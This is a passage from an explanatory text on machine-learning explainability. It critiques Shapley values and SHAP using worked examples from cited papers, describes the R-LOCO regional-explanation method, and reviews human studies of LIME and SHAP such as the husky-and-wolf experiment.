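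The number of queries needed depends on how fast the model's output can change as its input changes. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the analyst wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can change the output by 1%. By their formula, five queries are enough for a more than 90% chance of detecting such an effect. If the output can change ten times as fast, the number rises to 57. Varying ten features together takes roughly 20,000 queries in the first case and about 2 × 10¹⁴ in the second, so the approach suits narrow questions.

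For the function-start network, an analyst can test whether the output for a given input depends on a single byte by trying all 255 other values of that byte while keeping the other bytes the same. Five bytes have about a trillion combinations. An attribution is still useful because it can suggest which bytes to try first.

| Question | Direct check |
|---|---|
| Would the output change if this feature changed? | Vary the feature over the range of interest and keep the others fixed. |
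| Does the model use this feature? | Vary it in many different inputs. One change in the output proves that the model does. |
| Does the model rely on something it should not? | Change the suspect feature in realistic inputs and count how many predictions change. Then repeat the check with related features. |

### Shapley values and everyday explanations

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns predictions about the model's behaviour. Kumar and colleagues also object that Shapley values do not resemble the explanations people want. According to research they cite, people ask why one thing happened rather than another, whereas SHAP compares the output with the average output, which may not match any real case. For example, if a model outputs only 0 or 1 and its average output is 0.3, no case has the average output.

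People are also selective about causes. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, either of two mutations gives a beetle long wings, but only at certain temperatures. People prefer to explain the long wings by the temperature, even if they know which mutation the beetle has, because the temperature is necessary and neither mutation is. Shapley values instead split the credit equally between the mutation and the temperature when a long-winged beetle with one mutation is compared with a beetle that has neither the mutation nor the right temperature.

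Another example is a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. Removing any feature brings the expected output to zero, so all features get equal scores whatever their values. If two features equal 100 and 1, each scores 50. Raising the first by 1 adds 1 to the output, while raising the second by 1 adds 100. Equal scores are reasonable if the question is which features are necessary for the product, but they don't measure how changing a feature would affect the output.

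Conditional scores also depend on which features the analyst lists. In the earlier example of a patient with fever and cough, each symptom scored +1. If the record lists the cough twice, keeping either entry has the same effect under conditional replacement as keeping both. The formula of Kumar and colleagues then gives fever a score of ⅓ × 5 + ⅔ × (−3) = −1/3 and each cough entry a score of 7/6. The scores still add up to 2, but the fever now appears to count against sickness. Two auditors who disagree about whether to list a duplicate could therefore reach opposite conclusions about another feature.

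### Irrelevant features with high scores

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. Under this definition, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction when those features are fixed at their current values. A set is minimal if removing any feature loses the guarantee. In the paper's four-feature example, three features guarantee the prediction and the fourth is irrelevant.

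A simple alarm has the same structure. It sounds if it is unmuted and at least one of its three sensors is on. It is currently unmuted, but all three sensors are off, so it is silent. It would also be silent if muted, so the mute switch is irrelevant to this output. But if the reference data contain all 16 combinations of switch and sensor states equally often, the switch has a Shapley value of +0.27, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.23 of each sensor.

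*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outscore relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, extend the argument to classifiers with more than two classes. In one of these, the class is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. Otherwise it is the number of the last feature that equals 1, or 0 if there is none. For the input (1, 0, 0), x₁ alone decides whether the class is 1, but its score of −0.04 is smaller in magnitude than those of x₂ (−0.17) and x₃ (−0.29).

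This second example depends on treating class numbers as quantities, so that class 3 counts as three times class 1. An analyst would normally track the probability of the predicted class instead, and then x₁ scores +0.5 and the other two score zero, as they should. Switching to probability does not fix the alarm example, because the alarm has only two outcomes.

A better defence of the alarm's scores is that they measure something other than relevance. Leaving the alarm unmuted does make it more likely to sound, on average over the sensor readings, and the positive score correctly reflects this. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this defence but insist that irrelevant features should have no importance. They prove that the smallest changes that alter a prediction never involve an irrelevant feature. That is a good argument against using Shapley values to decide what to change, but a weaker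 one against using them to learn which facts made the outcome more or less likely.

The problem also occurs in published models. Huang and Marques-Silva computed exact Shapley values for two decision trees, one that diagnoses a disease and one that judges whether fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for 20% of the possible inputs to the first tree and 17% of those to the second. In five other models, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. These counts include inputs for which the top-ranked feature is relevant. For one patient, the irrelevant symptom petechiae (small spots on the skin) scored −0.14, larger in magnitude than the 0.04 of two relevant features, but age, also relevant, ranked first with 0.36. The calculations also treat all combinations of feature values as equally likely, although some are more common than others among real patients.

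Later papers from this line of research keep the Shapley formula and change v. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the misleading scores to the existing choices of v and lists properties that a replacement should have. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses a v inspired by games of voting power, in which a group of voters either wins or loses. A set of features has the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the alarm, each sensor then scores 1/3 and the mute switch scores zero.

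According to *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, this v is at least as hard to compute as the usual one. This difficulty is a particular problem for black-box users, because no random sample of queries can prove that a set of features guarantees the prediction, though a single query can show that it does not. The paper also describes simple changes to the SHAP software that achieve some but not all of the desired properties.

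### Regional explanations

Scores can also mix the rule a model applied to this input with rules it applies elsewhere. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel demonstrate this with a model that switches between two rules:

- if x₆ ≤ 0, the output is x₁ + x₂
- if x₆ > 0, the output is x₃ + x₄

All features are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. When x₆ is below zero, x₃ has no effect on the output unless x₆ changes too. But in half of the orders in which features can be added, x₃ is added before x₆, when there is still a 50% chance that the model will use the second rule, which depends on x₃. So x₃ scores x₃/4, while x₁ scores 3x₁/4. If x₁ = 0.2 and x₃ = 0.8, x₃ scores 0.20 and x₁ scores 0.15, even though x₁ is active and x₃ is not. Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version of this result for models that apply a different linear rule in each region. They also find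 that LIME has trouble identifying the active features.

Their alternative, R-LOCO, groups inputs for which the same features matter:

1. Train one model with all the features and another without each feature in turn.
2. For every input, record how much the error grows when each feature is missing.
3. Cluster the inputs by these increases.
4. Give each input the average increases for its cluster as its scores.

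If a cluster lies entirely within one region, the rules from other regions do not affect its scores. In the example with two rules, the two highest-scoring features were the active ones 97% of the time for R-LOCO, 53% for LIME and 41% for SHAP. SHAP's figure is surprisingly low, since by the formulas above, exact Shapley values should identify about 80% of the active features if x₆ is left out of the ranking, as the paper describes. Sampling error or an implementation detail may explain the gap. R-LOCO's advantage over exact SHAP is therefore probably much smaller than in this comparison, though the inactive features still get credit they should not get.

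R-LOCO's clustering can fail to separate inputs that follow different rules. If a model outputs x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when x₁ is negative, the errors are the same under both rules, so the clustering cannot distinguish them. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the sign of each change to the data used for clustering. The scores measure how much accuracy the model loses without a feature, but do not show whether the feature raises or lowers the output. All inputs in a cluster get the same scores, so an applicant would learn which features matter for similar applicants, but not how their own income affected the result.

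### How people use explanations

The best-known test with people is the husky and wolf experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

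The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the conditions favoured LIME. The researchers had planted a single flaw that anyone can recognise in a highlighted picture. The students saw no other kind of explanation, so a cruder method that also highlighted the background might have worked as well. Everyone answered the questions twice, and some students could have changed their minds after a second look at two suspicious mistakes, even without an explanation.

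In another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, people recruited online compared the earlier classifier of posts on Christianity and atheism, which relied on headers and authors' names, with a version trained without many of those words. The first classified 94.0% of newsgroup posts correctly but only 57.3% of new web pages, compared with 88.6% and 69.0% for the second, so test accuracy would have favoured the worse classifier. Participants who saw explanations of six posts were good at picking the better one, and they did better with LIME than with the greedy method described earlier. The experiment had no control group that chose without explanations.

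In a third experiment, online workers who knew nothing about machine learning marked words in LIME's explanations that the worse classifier should ignore, such as a poster's name, which has nothing to do with religion. The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words. Its accuracy on the web pages improved over three rounds, which took about 11 minutes of work per classifier.

The studies that Kumar and colleagues review are less encouraging. Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Weerts and colleagues (2019) found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. These results may differ from those of the husky experiment because the tasks were different. The students in that experiment only had to notice snow in the highlighted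 patches. Someone judging a single prediction also has to know whether the highlighted features should lead to that output, which a list of scores doesn't show.
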